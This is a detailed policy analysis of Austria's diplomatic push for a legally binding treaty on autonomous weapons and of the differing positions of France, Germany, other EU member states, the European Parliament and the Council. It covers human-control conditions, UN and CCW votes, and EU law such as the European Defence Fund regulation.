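# Austria's Foreign Ministry and the EU's divided positions on autonomous weapons

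## What does Austria want, and where could it be agreed?

An autonomous weapons system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Austria wants a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and set legal limits on the rest. It has argued for this at the United Nations for years and has tried to persuade the other European Union governments to support it. All 27 member states accept that humans must keep control over the use of force, but they disagree on whether that requires new law and on what legal form any new rules should take.

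### Which weapons are at issue

Once its crew switches it on, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies mount on warships, can find an incoming missile, track it and open fire without anyone approving the shot. *Ethical discourses on autonomous weapon systems* (Phillips, 2025), a chapter in a series from Austria's National Defence Academy, lists the Phalanx and the Patriot air-defence system among weapons that can run either this way or with a person confirming each attack. Specialists call a person who confirms each attack a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" only watches and can step in, and a system with its human "out of the loop" runs without real-time supervision.

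A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced it is, because a pilot picks the target and fires. Software that analyses intelligence and suggests targets to an officer, who then decides, is not one either. Austria deals with such decision-support systems separately. In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, it asked for safeguards on how people work with them, but described autonomous weapons as a specific issue with its own talks.

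The definition of an autonomous weapon is not settled. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, reproduces the wording that a UN expert group had provisionally agreed by then, under which a "lethal" autonomous weapon can, after activation, select and engage a target without further intervention by an operator. Austria uses nearly the same words but drops "lethal", arguing that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death. Phillips sees a problem with the word "select". If it means only "sense", the definition would cover a German torpedo of 1943 that homed in on sound, along with most modern guided munitions. The British government has defined autonomous weapons far more narrowly, as machines with a human level of situational understanding, which puts the problem off to a distant future. Austria leans towards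 a broad reading, under which the parts of a system need not be in the same place.

### Two forums and two kinds of text

The expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states add a protocol for each kind of weapon. One protocol banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) cites this as a precedent for autonomous weapons. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

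The threat to block consensus is often enough to weaken a text. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* describes how a small group of highly militarised states diluted the expert group's reports and held off negotiations that most participants wanted. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, some governments objected to the word "negotiate" and the parties settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian as reporting that the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years, though that must leave aside a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants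 of war. Governments keep returning to the CCW because the United States, Russia and China all belong to it, and a protocol agreed there would have their assent.

In the UN General Assembly, each member state has one vote and none has a veto. Disarmament resolutions start in its First Committee, where a majority is enough to pass them, but they are not legally binding. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiation".

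Austria works in both the CCW and the UN General Assembly. Kmentt (2026), its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, explained why to an Asian security forum in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*. Some states are not in the CCW, he said, while autonomous weapons will be fairly cheap and spread easily. The CCW's expert group also concentrates on the law of war, and so neglects proliferation, the risk of escalation, human rights and criminal law. Debates in the Assembly let the missing states take part, and they put pressure on the expert group to finish.

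A majority in the UN General Assembly can also open treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Like-minded states can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Objectors cannot block a treaty made in either way, but they don't have to join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. The choice of forum is therefore partly a choice between a weaker treaty that includes the military powers and a stronger one that doesn't. When heise online asked in 2024 whether Austria was preparing to take such a route, Kmentt answered that the discussions must urgently lead to negotiations, "in whatever format" (*More speed required in regulating autonomous weapons systems*).

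The legal form of an agreement is a separate question from where it is negotiated. A binding instrument, whether a free-standing treaty or a CCW protocol, creates legal obligations for the states that join it. A political declaration records shared commitments, and a government that breaks them faces criticism but no legal claim. The expert group adopted its text, the "set of elements", in September without deciding what it should become, so it could still become either. Le Poidevin (2026) had described it as non-binding in a Reuters report in March.

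Austria supports declarations as complements to a treaty. It has endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, whose oversight working group it chairs with Germany, and the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems. But Austria (2025) told a UN meeting in New York that "only a legally-binding instrument" can deal with the many concerns about autonomous weapons.

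### What Austria would prohibit and what it would restrict

In 2018 Austria called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the first Western democracy to do so according to Phillips. Its position has since become more detailed. Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023), which it submitted to the expert group, sets out a two-tier approach: prohibit some autonomous weapons, regulate all the others. The paper begins with the people who authorise a weapon's use, and makes three demands of them:

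1. They must understand how the system functions. That includes knowing what will trigger an attack, even one that nobody intended, and being able to trace the outcome back to a human agent.
2. They must assess the setting in which they will use it, and how conditions there could set it off over the time it is running.
3. They must limit how long it operates, over what area and how many attacks it can make, as far as they need to in order to judge the likely results in legal terms. They must also be able to adjust, interrupt or switch off the system if it would otherwise run on outside the situation they assessed.

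In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria added target types to this list of possible limits and asked that the operator be able to assess the foreseeable effects morally as well as legally. Together, these conditions are what Austria means by meaningful human control.

Austria's first prohibition would cover any system that cannot meet all three conditions, because nobody can adequately explain, predict or control its effects. The second would cover weapons that select and attack people in a way that violates human dignity and the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. All other autonomous weapons would stay lawful under rules that secure human control.

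The Phalanx would probably pass this test, because it fires at a narrow class of objects close to the ship and the crew can shut it down. A drone released over a town for several hours to look for people who match a sensor profile would probably fail the third condition and might well fall under the dignity rule too. Systems that keep learning after deployment are harder to classify. In 2025, Austria's diplomats asked when a system that has changed its own behaviour needs a fresh legal review and how much it may learn while in operation, but they left both questions open.

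Phillips objects that Austria demands "significant" human control without saying what would count as significant. The working paper partly answers this by setting out what a commander must know and limit, but its thresholds are vague. Understanding must be "adequate", and limits apply "to the extent necessary". The dignity rule is even vaguer. It bans attacks on people only if they happen in an unacceptable manner, and the paper gives no example of an acceptable one. Austria has asked for more detailed work on rules for weapons aimed at people.

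Under the proposals, states would have to keep reviewing a weapon system and the data behind it throughout research, development, purchase and use. They would also have to guard against hacking, algorithmic bias and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. Austria also wants rules that nobody can evade by adding a person who merely approves the machine's recommendations.

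A case in Phillips's chapter illustrates that last worry. On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and killed its crew. The battery's operators had orders to engage; the system did not fire on its own. But they knew of no friendly aircraft nearby, and their outdated equipment could not connect to other radars that might have exposed the mistake. The system had humans in the loop, but they did not meet Austria's first two conditions.

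### The reasons Austria gives

Austria accepts much of the argument that existing law is enough. Its diplomats said in 2025 that international law already applies in full to autonomous weapons, and that any weapon that cannot comply with it is already illegal. But they argue that a treaty is needed because states wrote the law for humans, and applying it to algorithms without further guidance would establish practices that are hard to reverse. The expert group's debates lend this some support, since governments there understood "control" and "predictability" quite differently. The duty to review the legality of new weapons, which stems from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, does not solve the problem either, because reviewers need specific rules to test a weapon strictly.

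Austria's main legal concern is accountability. Criminal liability generally depends on knowledge or intent, and a commander who could not foresee what a machine would do may have had neither. Some might even choose autonomous weapons to spread the blame. Because police and security forces could use the same technology, Austria wants the discussion to cover human rights law and criminal law as well as the law of war.

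Austria is also concerned about the danger to civilians. A fighter can stop being a lawful target within moments, by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight, and Austria doubts that a system working from statistical probability would detect the change. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose work Phillips discusses, has argued by contrast that a machine programmed with legal constraints might spare more civilians than soldiers do, because soldiers make lethal mistakes when they are exhausted, afraid or vengeful. Phillips finds too little evidence from contested battlefields to settle the matter.

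Austria objects on ethical grounds to reducing people to data points and delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, an objection that would apply even to a very accurate weapon. Its diplomats tie this objection to the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people even where no treaty rule does. The clause gives the moral argument some legal basis, but governments can interpret "public conscience" very differently.

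Austria also has more practical security concerns. Armed groups, terrorists and criminals could get hold of these weapons. Militaries want them for their speed, but opposing systems that react to each other could escalate a clash before anyone had time to try to defuse it. Austria also fears an arms race, a lower threshold for going to war, and attacks that nobody can trace.

### Who makes the policy

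The Foreign Ministry in Vienna handles this work, mainly through its department for disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation. Alexander Kmentt, a career diplomat, led the department for years and was still its director when Austria held its conference on autonomous weapons in April 2024. By April 2026 he had become Austria's permanent representative to the UN in Geneva, where the CCW meets.

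Kmentt was also one of the architects of the nuclear ban treaty, and International Relations Review's *Austria in the 21st Century Oppenheimer Moment* (2024) describes Austria as using similar strategies now. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden sought a cluster munitions treaty inside the CCW in their *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument* (2006). Two years later, Austria signed one that states had negotiated outside the CCW. Austria is also militarily neutral, but its diplomats did not invoke neutrality in the 2024 submission or the 2025 remarks, so any link between neutrality and its stance on autonomous weapons is conjecture.

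Alexander Schallenberg, foreign minister at the time of the Vienna conference, gave the subject political weight and called it this generation's "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the design of the atomic bomb. The Austrian Embassy in Washington's *Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg Named "Arms Control Person of the Year"* credits the ministry's whole team for the award. His successor, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, has kept the same position. In September 2026 she backed the UN Secretary-General's call for an international instrument, according to Al Bayan's *النمسا تدعو إلى صياغة قواعد دولية تنظم استخدام الأسلحة ذاتية التشغيل* (2026).

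Parliament supports the ministry. On 30 November 2026 the foreign affairs committee of the National Council, the lower house, unanimously asked Meinl-Reisinger to keep working for a binding ban on autonomous weapons without human control over target selection and the use of force, a legal framework for all other autonomous weapons, and a united position among EU states. The parties disagreed about what Austria should do at home. According to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026), the Greens wanted a national law against fully autonomous weapons, which their deputy David Stögmüller thought Austria needed to be credible abroad. Gudrun Kugler of the governing People's Party said there were concerns about Austria acting alone. Stögmüller had the impression that the resistance came from a single section of the Defence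 Ministry.

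## Where do France, Germany and other EU governments differ from Austria?

France and Germany want to ban a narrower range of autonomous weapons than Austria does and to keep the talks inside the CCW. In 2018 France refused to negotiate any new law on these weapons, but by 2024 it wanted a new CCW protocol. Germany was by then working towards what it called an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania differ more from Austria, and all abstained on its General Assembly resolution in 2024.

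### The split of 2017 and 2018

France and Germany submitted a joint working paper to the expert group's first session in November 2017. They proposed a political declaration and a committee of technical experts within the CCW to follow the technology.

In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument that would ensure "meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots. These functions are chiefly selecting and attacking targets. The mandate would have started negotiations on a legal text but would not itself have banned any weapons. Brazil later described the aim as a "legally binding positive obligation" to ensure human control, according to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban*. Such an obligation would require armed forces to keep control of whatever autonomous weapons they use, whereas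 a ban would only prohibit certain types.

Most governments at the August meeting wanted negotiations to begin in 2019. PAX (2019), a Dutch peace organisation, counted 26 states that had called for a ban on autonomous weapons by then, including Austria and China, although China wanted to ban only their use. But the CCW decides by consensus, and Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* reported in April that France had joined Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States in rejecting negotiations on new law. The August session ended without agreement on how to secure human control.

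Germany was not among the five states that rejected negotiations. ECFR, a European think tank, attributed Germany's support for the declaration largely to its relations with France. Germany wanted a joint position with France, especially after Donald Trump's election, and France would not support a full ban. The declaration was supposed to be a first step that everyone could accept.

In 2019, the CCW's parties adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which France and Germany then presented as a political declaration under the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic initiative. The NGO Article 36 was unimpressed and said the new label let the two governments argue that they had made good on earlier statements. Ten of the eleven principles dated from the previous year's talks, so the declaration added very little.

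### How far the gap has narrowed

The two-tier approach brought the sides closer. In a joint working paper, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) asked the expert group to agree on two commitments. States would outlaw lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. Austria's approach has the same structure. The seven governments did not say whether the commitments should be legally binding. Their term, "normative and operational framework", could describe either a protocol or a declaration.

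A second joint paper, from March 2024, was more specific. Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway wrote it, and France (2024) attached it to its submission to the UN Secretary-General. They would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that

- are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot distinguish civilians, enemy fighters, and fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight;
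- have effects that nobody can limit, anticipate and control as the law of war requires;
- operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command;
- by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

Much of this restates existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering. The rule on uncontrollable effects is close to Austria's first prohibition. The ban on weapons outside human control is narrower than it sounds. The paper defines these as systems that can set their own objectives, or change their programme or mission without a human validating the change, and few commanders would want such systems.

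The drone that spends several hours searching a town for people is not outside human control in the French and German sense if an officer set its mission and it keeps to that mission. To object to the drone, France and Germany would have to show that it cannot tell fighters from civilians or that its effects are unpredictable. Austria could also object that nobody can assess conditions across a whole town for that long.

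The definitions differ too. The 2024 paper covers only "lethal" systems, a word Austria rejects, and excludes "automated systems". That exclusion might apply to a gun like the Phalanx, depending on where automation ends and autonomy begins.

#### Human control

France asks for "sufficient" human control and Austria for "meaningful" control, but their requirements overlap a great deal. Both want people to understand a system well enough to predict and explain its behaviour, and want limits on its targets, area and time of operation. Germany (2024) saw broad agreement on the substance, "whatever language countries choose".

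The governments disagree about the exceptions. The 2022 paper calls for the ability to deactivate a system if necessary, "unless technically not feasible". Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that can complete an attack alone is valuable. Under the 2022 wording, an army could argue that a jammed drone falls within the exception. Austria's working paper requires the ability to interrupt a weapon whenever it would otherwise keep operating outside the situation its operators assessed. A drone that flies for three minutes over a known stretch of front could meet that requirement, but one that flies for an hour behind enemy lines probably couldn't.

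The 2022 paper similarly exempts states from making it possible to review an attack afterwards if such a review is "technically or operationally not feasible". Austria, by contrast, wants every outcome to be traceable to a human agent.

France also accepts that human control can take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life, from design to use. Austria would also regulate a weapon's whole life, but its three conditions concern the people who authorise an attack. Good testing and well-written rules of engagement would therefore matter more in France's approach than in Austria's.

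#### Weapons aimed at people

Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the ICRC, campaigners and many governments want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Austria's position is slightly less strict, because its dignity rule could leave some attacks on people lawful.

None of the four prohibitions in the 2024 paper mentions dignity, and the 2022 paper mentions ethics only in its proposed preamble. The 2024 paper relies on the ordinary law of war to protect people. It would ban systems that cannot recognise who is a lawful target, and it asks states to control or limit the types of target that permitted systems can attack. A weapon that reliably killed only enemy soldiers could therefore be lawful under the French and German position, while Austria might still prohibit it.

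France is also more hopeful about the technology than Austria, whose case for a treaty focuses on the risks. In its 2024 submission, France wrote that progress "should not be unduly hampered", since autonomy could give commanders a more accurate picture of a battlefield, reduce harm to bystanders and protect soldiers.

#### Legal form

France has moved furthest on this point. In its 2024 submission, it supports negotiating and adopting an additional protocol to the CCW. In its November 2024 statement, Germany promises to work for prohibition and regulation "in the framework of the CCW", which it calls uniquely suited to the task, but does not mention a protocol.

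*Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) lists Germany among the governments that supported treaty negotiations at Austria's Vienna conference in April 2024, and Italy among those that preferred the CCW. Germany was not ready to leave the CCW, however. In its statement for a meeting that November, it welcomed Austria's latest resolution partly because the text underlined the central role of the expert group. In a paper for the same meeting, France (2024) wrote that completing the CCW process offered the best chance of an effective framework, whereas Austria was prepared to consider other routes.

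The governments worked around the difference in a joint statement in September 2025. Speaking for 42 states, Brazil called the expert group's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" and said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW. The statement does not require the instrument to be legally binding. Austria accepted this omission, and France and Germany agreed that it was time to negotiate. The statement also noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a looser phrase than Austria's "meaningful human control".

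Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Ireland and four non-EU countries proposed negotiations on a new CCW protocol in October 2026. Despite the compromise, France and Germany did not co-sponsor the proposal. France had supported a protocol two years earlier, so a dislike of binding law does not explain its absence. One guess is that it feared that naming the legal form at the start would invite a veto from the military powers.

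### Where the 27 members stand

The votes in the table come from the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The signatories come from Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) and from a version that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted that November on behalf of 44 states. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists the co-sponsors of Austria's 2025 resolution, and Løvold identifies who wrote the protocol proposal.

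| EU members | Vote on Austria's 2024 resolution | 2025 joint statement | Co-sponsored 2025 resolution | Proposed a protocol, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Ireland | Yes | Joined | Yes | Yes |
| Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden | Yes | Joined | No | No |
| Hungary | Yes | Joined in November | No | No |
| Malta | Yes | Did not join | Yes | No |
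| Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Greece, Netherlands, Slovakia | Yes | Did not join | No | No |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania | Abstained | Did not join | No | No |

By November 2025, 15 of the 27 EU members had publicly called for negotiations on the basis of the draft, but only Belgium and Ireland had joined Austria in all four columns by the following autumn. Voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than proposing a treaty does. The Netherlands chaired the expert group from 2024 and probably stayed out of the joint statement to remain neutral.

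In September 2026 Brazil delivered an updated statement on behalf of 47 states. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that had by then supported negotiations based on the draft. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members. The group added that some of the 76 had not yet explicitly supported a legal instrument.

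The eastern abstentions were new in 2024. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists no EU member as voting against or abstaining when the Assembly adopted Austria's first resolution in December 2023. A year later the five abstained together with Ukraine, while the other 22 EU members voted in favour. The vote on the 2025 resolution was 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Fifteen states had abstained in 2024, so at least eight of them must have voted differently or stayed away in 2025, though the totals do not identify them. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour of that year's resolution, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

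Fear of Russia, the obvious explanation for the abstentions, cannot fully account for them. Finland has a longer border with Russia than any of the five, yet it voted yes and joined the 2025 statement. In 2018 Estonia and Finland had written a joint paper on how to categorise autonomous weapons, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the expert group's documents. The timing does not fit well either, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was nearly two years old when the Assembly voted in 2023.

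The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views, whereas the 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York, outside the CCW. The five may have objected to a second forum as much as to limits on weapons. Their military plans could also have played a part. Human Rights Watch (2024) observed that many of the abstaining states were investing heavily in military AI, but it was describing a wider group that included China, India and Israel.

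### The arguments against a treaty

Some governments said in 2018 that the law of war already applied in full to autonomous weapons and that, in the words PAX quotes, "no further legal measures were needed". The 2022 paper starts from the same premise and regards weapons that cannot comply with the law of war as "de facto prohibited". But it says that states must do more to put the prohibition into practice at national level, which would still leave each government to judge its own weapons.

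Austria's main reply is that states wrote existing law for humans. Its diplomats added in 2025 that the depth of the expert group's discussions was an acknowledgement of challenges "which require legal action". This goes too far, because a government can discuss a problem for years and still prefer a declaration. France's change of position is better evidence, because it shows that a government can accept existing law and still support new law. France continues to hold that existing law applies in full, but it now wants a protocol with specific rules on human control, testing and training.

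France values the CCW because the states developing military AI belong to it, and a treaty among states with no such weapons would restrain very little. Liechtenstein responded to this objection at the UN that "the principled resistance of very few States" should not stop the majority from setting standards and benefiting from them. That is a good argument for having standards, but it does not show that Russia or China would follow them.

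Waiting for the major powers also has a drawback. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the goal of Austria's resolution "unacceptable". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, told the Vienna conference that the CCW was "a dead end" because Russia and others could block any meaningful measure. The November 2026 outcome was not quite that bad, but Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Russian opposition had weakened it. The French and German preference for the CCW makes sense only if Russia, China and the United States eventually agree to something there.

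The security argument has grown stronger since Russia invaded Ukraine. If Russia builds autonomous weapons without limits, a neighbour that has accepted limits could be at a disadvantage. The British government similarly said that even defining the weapons would be "a gift to our adversaries". Aguirre called this an excuse, Computer Weekly reported, and pointed out that the treaty on biological weapons contains no precise definitions. But inspectors would find it much harder to check what a drone's software can do than to count missiles, so a state that kept the rules might never know whether its enemy did.

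In a 2023 joint appeal quoted by Computer Weekly, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric argued that clear red lines "will benefit all States" in the current security landscape. Their argument is strongest for weapons that nobody can predict or control, because a country defending its own territory would be using them among its own troops and civilians. Air defences that fire at incoming missiles would remain lawful under the Austrian proposals too. Militaries would lose most from limits on weapons such as long-range drones that keep searching for targets after jamming has cut them off from their operators, and Austria's conditions for these weapons are stricter than those in the 2022 paper.

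## What have the European Parliament and the EU said, and why is there no common position?

The European Parliament has called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2014 and for a treaty since 2018. EU governments also speak jointly about these weapons, and in July 2026 all 27 supported negotiations on "an instrument". But they have never agreed that the instrument should be legally binding, so Austria cannot present its main demand as the EU's position.

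### What Parliament asked for

Parliament first called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in a resolution on armed drones, which it adopted on 27 February 2014 by 534 votes to 49, with 85 abstentions. The resolution dealt mainly with targeted killings by remotely piloted aircraft, but in one clause Parliament asked the member states, the Council (where national ministers meet) and the High Representative (the EU's foreign policy chief) to ban "the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons". Parliament also wanted the Council to adopt a common position on armed drones. The Council had still not done so in 2017, when Parliament published a study it had commissioned, called *Towards an EU common position on the use of armed drones*.

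The resolution of 12 September 2018 dealt only with autonomous weapons, and passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Parliament wanted a common position in place before the CCW's parties met that November, and wanted it to ensure "meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems". It also urged governments to work towards negotiations on a legally binding ban. Austria, Brazil and Chile had used very similar language when they proposed their negotiating mandate only weeks earlier.

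Parliament's definition was much narrower than Austria's. The resolution left out systems that defend ships, troops or populations against incoming missiles, munitions and aircraft, so it would not cover the Phalanx, a gun that Austria would count as an autonomous weapon and regulate. It also stated that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons at the time, and a ban on weapons that no EU army had was fairly easy to vote for. The EU had no common position by the end of November, which was unsurprising because France was then refusing to negotiate any new law.

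On 20 January 2021 Parliament passed a resolution on AI and international law by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. The smaller majority is not good evidence of weaker support for a ban, because the resolution also covered health care, the courts and mass surveillance. Parliament again called for a prohibition of weapons without meaningful human control, but it now accepted that lethal autonomous weapons could be lawful as a last resort if humans controlled them. This is close to the two-tier approach, which France, Germany and five other governments proposed a year later. Parliament has since repeated its call for a treaty in resolutions on defence policy, but governments have still not adopted that position.

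### Why governments can disregard Parliament

The Treaty on European Union leaves foreign and security policy largely to national governments. Article 24 rules out legislation in this field, so Parliament has no law to amend or block. Under Article 36, the High Representative must consult Parliament and ensure that its views "are duly taken into consideration". Neither the High Representative nor the Council has to adopt those views, and Parliament could not easily sue them for rejecting its position, because the EU's Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over foreign policy.

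Under Article 31, the Council normally decides unanimously. The article allows majority votes in a few cases, but never on decisions with military or defence implications. A government that dislikes a proposal can let it pass through "constructive abstention", in which it accepts that the decision commits the EU but need not apply it. Austria, Ireland and Malta did this in 2022 when the EU began to finance weapons for Ukraine. A government that opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons could also abstain to let a position Austria supports pass, but it does not have to.

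The EU makes most of its statements on disarmament through a less formal process. Its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, drafts a statement, the 27 governments agree on the wording, and an EU representative reads it out. Any government can also speak for itself. At the General Assembly's First Committee in 2025, the Dutch ambassador began by offering remarks "in addition to the statement delivered by the European Union", according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*. The 15 EU members that joined Brazil's statement on negotiations were also speaking for themselves.

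This arrangement removes much of the pressure on governments to agree. Austria can campaign for a treaty in its own name, and governments with doubts can stay silent. A formal common position could even hurt Austria. Article 29 requires national policies to conform to positions the Council has adopted, so a position that named the CCW as the only acceptable forum would make it harder for Austria to negotiate elsewhere. Austria would gain from a formal position only if the position were close to what it already wants.

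### What all 27 accept

In 2018, EU diplomats told the expert group that humans should decide on the use of lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable for the results. They took no position on which weapons to prohibit. The EU's joint position has since become more specific. The *EU Statement* to the First Committee called for "appropriate levels of human control" and supported the two-tier approach.

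In autumn 2025, the European Union's *Statement on Conventional Weapons* to the First Committee replaced that phrase with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". It also set a deadline for the CCW to "deliver concrete results by the end of 2026". It was rather cautious about the two-tier approach, saying that the approach "offers a path" towards the "possible prohibition and regulation" of these weapons. A few weeks later, in a working paper for the CCW's parties, the European Union (2025) again recalled its plain "support" for the approach. The difference may only reflect who drafted each text, but it suggests that governments had not settled how firmly to commit themselves.

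All of these texts are based on the law of war and treat the CCW as the relevant forum. In the 2025 First Committee statement, the EU "welcomes" the expert group's work but only "notes" the consultations held in New York that May, which Austria's 2024 resolution had set up. Diplomats choose such verbs carefully, and these signal less support for the consultations as an alternative to the CCW. Five member states had abstained on the resolution, so a statement on behalf of all 27 could not easily praise them.

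The agreed language is broad enough for Ukraine to accept. Ukraine is not an EU member and had abstained alongside those five, but it aligned itself with the First Committee statement and co-submitted the working paper. It relies heavily on drones to defend itself and evidently did not see "context-appropriate" control as a threat to its war effort. That makes the phrase useful for gathering support, but also shows how little it requires. None of the joint texts explains what a commander must know about a weapon or how long it may operate, which Austria's three conditions are meant to address.

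In July 2026 the governments went further. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on EU priorities at the United Nations* (2026), they undertook to work "towards negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons within the CCW, "without prejudging its nature". Ministers adopt such conclusions by consensus, so Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania also accepted this goal, although none had joined the 2025 joint statement. An instrument could be a protocol or a political declaration.

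### What is missing

The EU can call for a treaty when its members agree on one. In the same July conclusions, the governments called for the "immediate commencement and early conclusion of negotiations" on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, and for the nuclear test ban treaty to enter into force. On autonomous weapons, they wrote "instrument" without specifying its legal form.

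A joint call for a treaty would have to include the words "legally binding" and specify which weapons to prohibit. The governments have also not said what they would do if the CCW talks failed. Austria has been ready to consider other routes since at least 2024, while France and Germany want to stay in the CCW.

The Council does not publish a record of who objected to which words in its conclusions, so we can only guess who kept "legally binding" out. France is unlikely to have objected, since it has supported a binding protocol since 2024. The five eastern members are more likely, given their abstentions. The omission may also have been tactical. The expert group's mandate left the legal form open, and any EU demand for a treaty might have given the United States and Russia a reason to refuse talks. Even a government that wanted a treaty could have accepted the vaguer wording to avoid that.

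The conclusions were the EU's strongest joint position in 2026. On 11 August, an EU representative told the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva, that human control over the use of force must be maintained "at all times". The European Union's *Statement on New types of weapons of mass destruction, Transparency in Armaments* (2026) also praises the speed, scale and precision that AI can bring to military operations, and warns of miscalculation and unintended escalation. It does not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the Conference was not handling that subject, so the omission is weak evidence of reluctance. Still, the EU said in the same speech that the ban on chemical weapons had "no gap requiring new legal instruments", and did not say whether the law on military AI had such a gap.

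Esther Barbé and Diego Badell's chapter *The European Union and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020) and Diego Badell and Lewin Schmitt's article *Contested views?* (2022) both describe member states that shared a concern for human control but were divided over a ban. That concern remains, but the studies date from before the two-tier approach became the EU's joint line and before France supported a protocol. EU governments could not agree to negotiate in 2018, but by 2026 they had agreed to do so and were divided over the legal form, the forum and the details of human control.

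### Where the EU has made binding rules

The EU has one law that restricts autonomous weapons, the regulation that set up the European Defence Fund. The fund pays for joint research and development by companies and institutes in different member states, with a budget of just under €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Because it comes under industrial and research policy, Parliament and the Council both had to agree to the regulation, and the Council did not need unanimity. Parliament had announced in its 2018 resolution that it would seek limits on autonomous weapons in the fund's rules.

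Article 10(6) of the regulation, adopted in April 2021, bars the fund from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. The fund can still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

Each of these phrases narrows the rule. A weapon that attacks only radars or empty vehicles is not covered, and a gun that shoots down missiles would qualify for money on two grounds. The article also requires only "the possibility" of control. The developer of the drone that searches a town for people might qualify for funding if an operator could approve or stop each attack, even if the army that bought it later let it attack alone. Austria's conditions apply to the use of a weapon, so they would cover that army's decision. The article also does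 not stop any government from developing such a drone with its own money.

In *Towards comprehensive regulation*, a policy brief for a student-run think tank, Kulueva and Bidas (2025) criticise EU legislation for defining lethal autonomous weapons inadequately. This matters because officials have to decide which projects the ban covers. Even so, the article that sets out the ban uses Austria's preferred term, "meaningful human control", which the joint diplomatic statements of 2025 avoid. Governments accepted stronger language for a spending rule than for their diplomacy, probably because the rule required so little of them.

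The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not regulate autonomous weapons. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", the Act would apply if a police force took over a military system for ordinary law enforcement. That partly addresses Austria's worry that these weapons will spread from armies to police, though it would not help where a government could claim a national security purpose.

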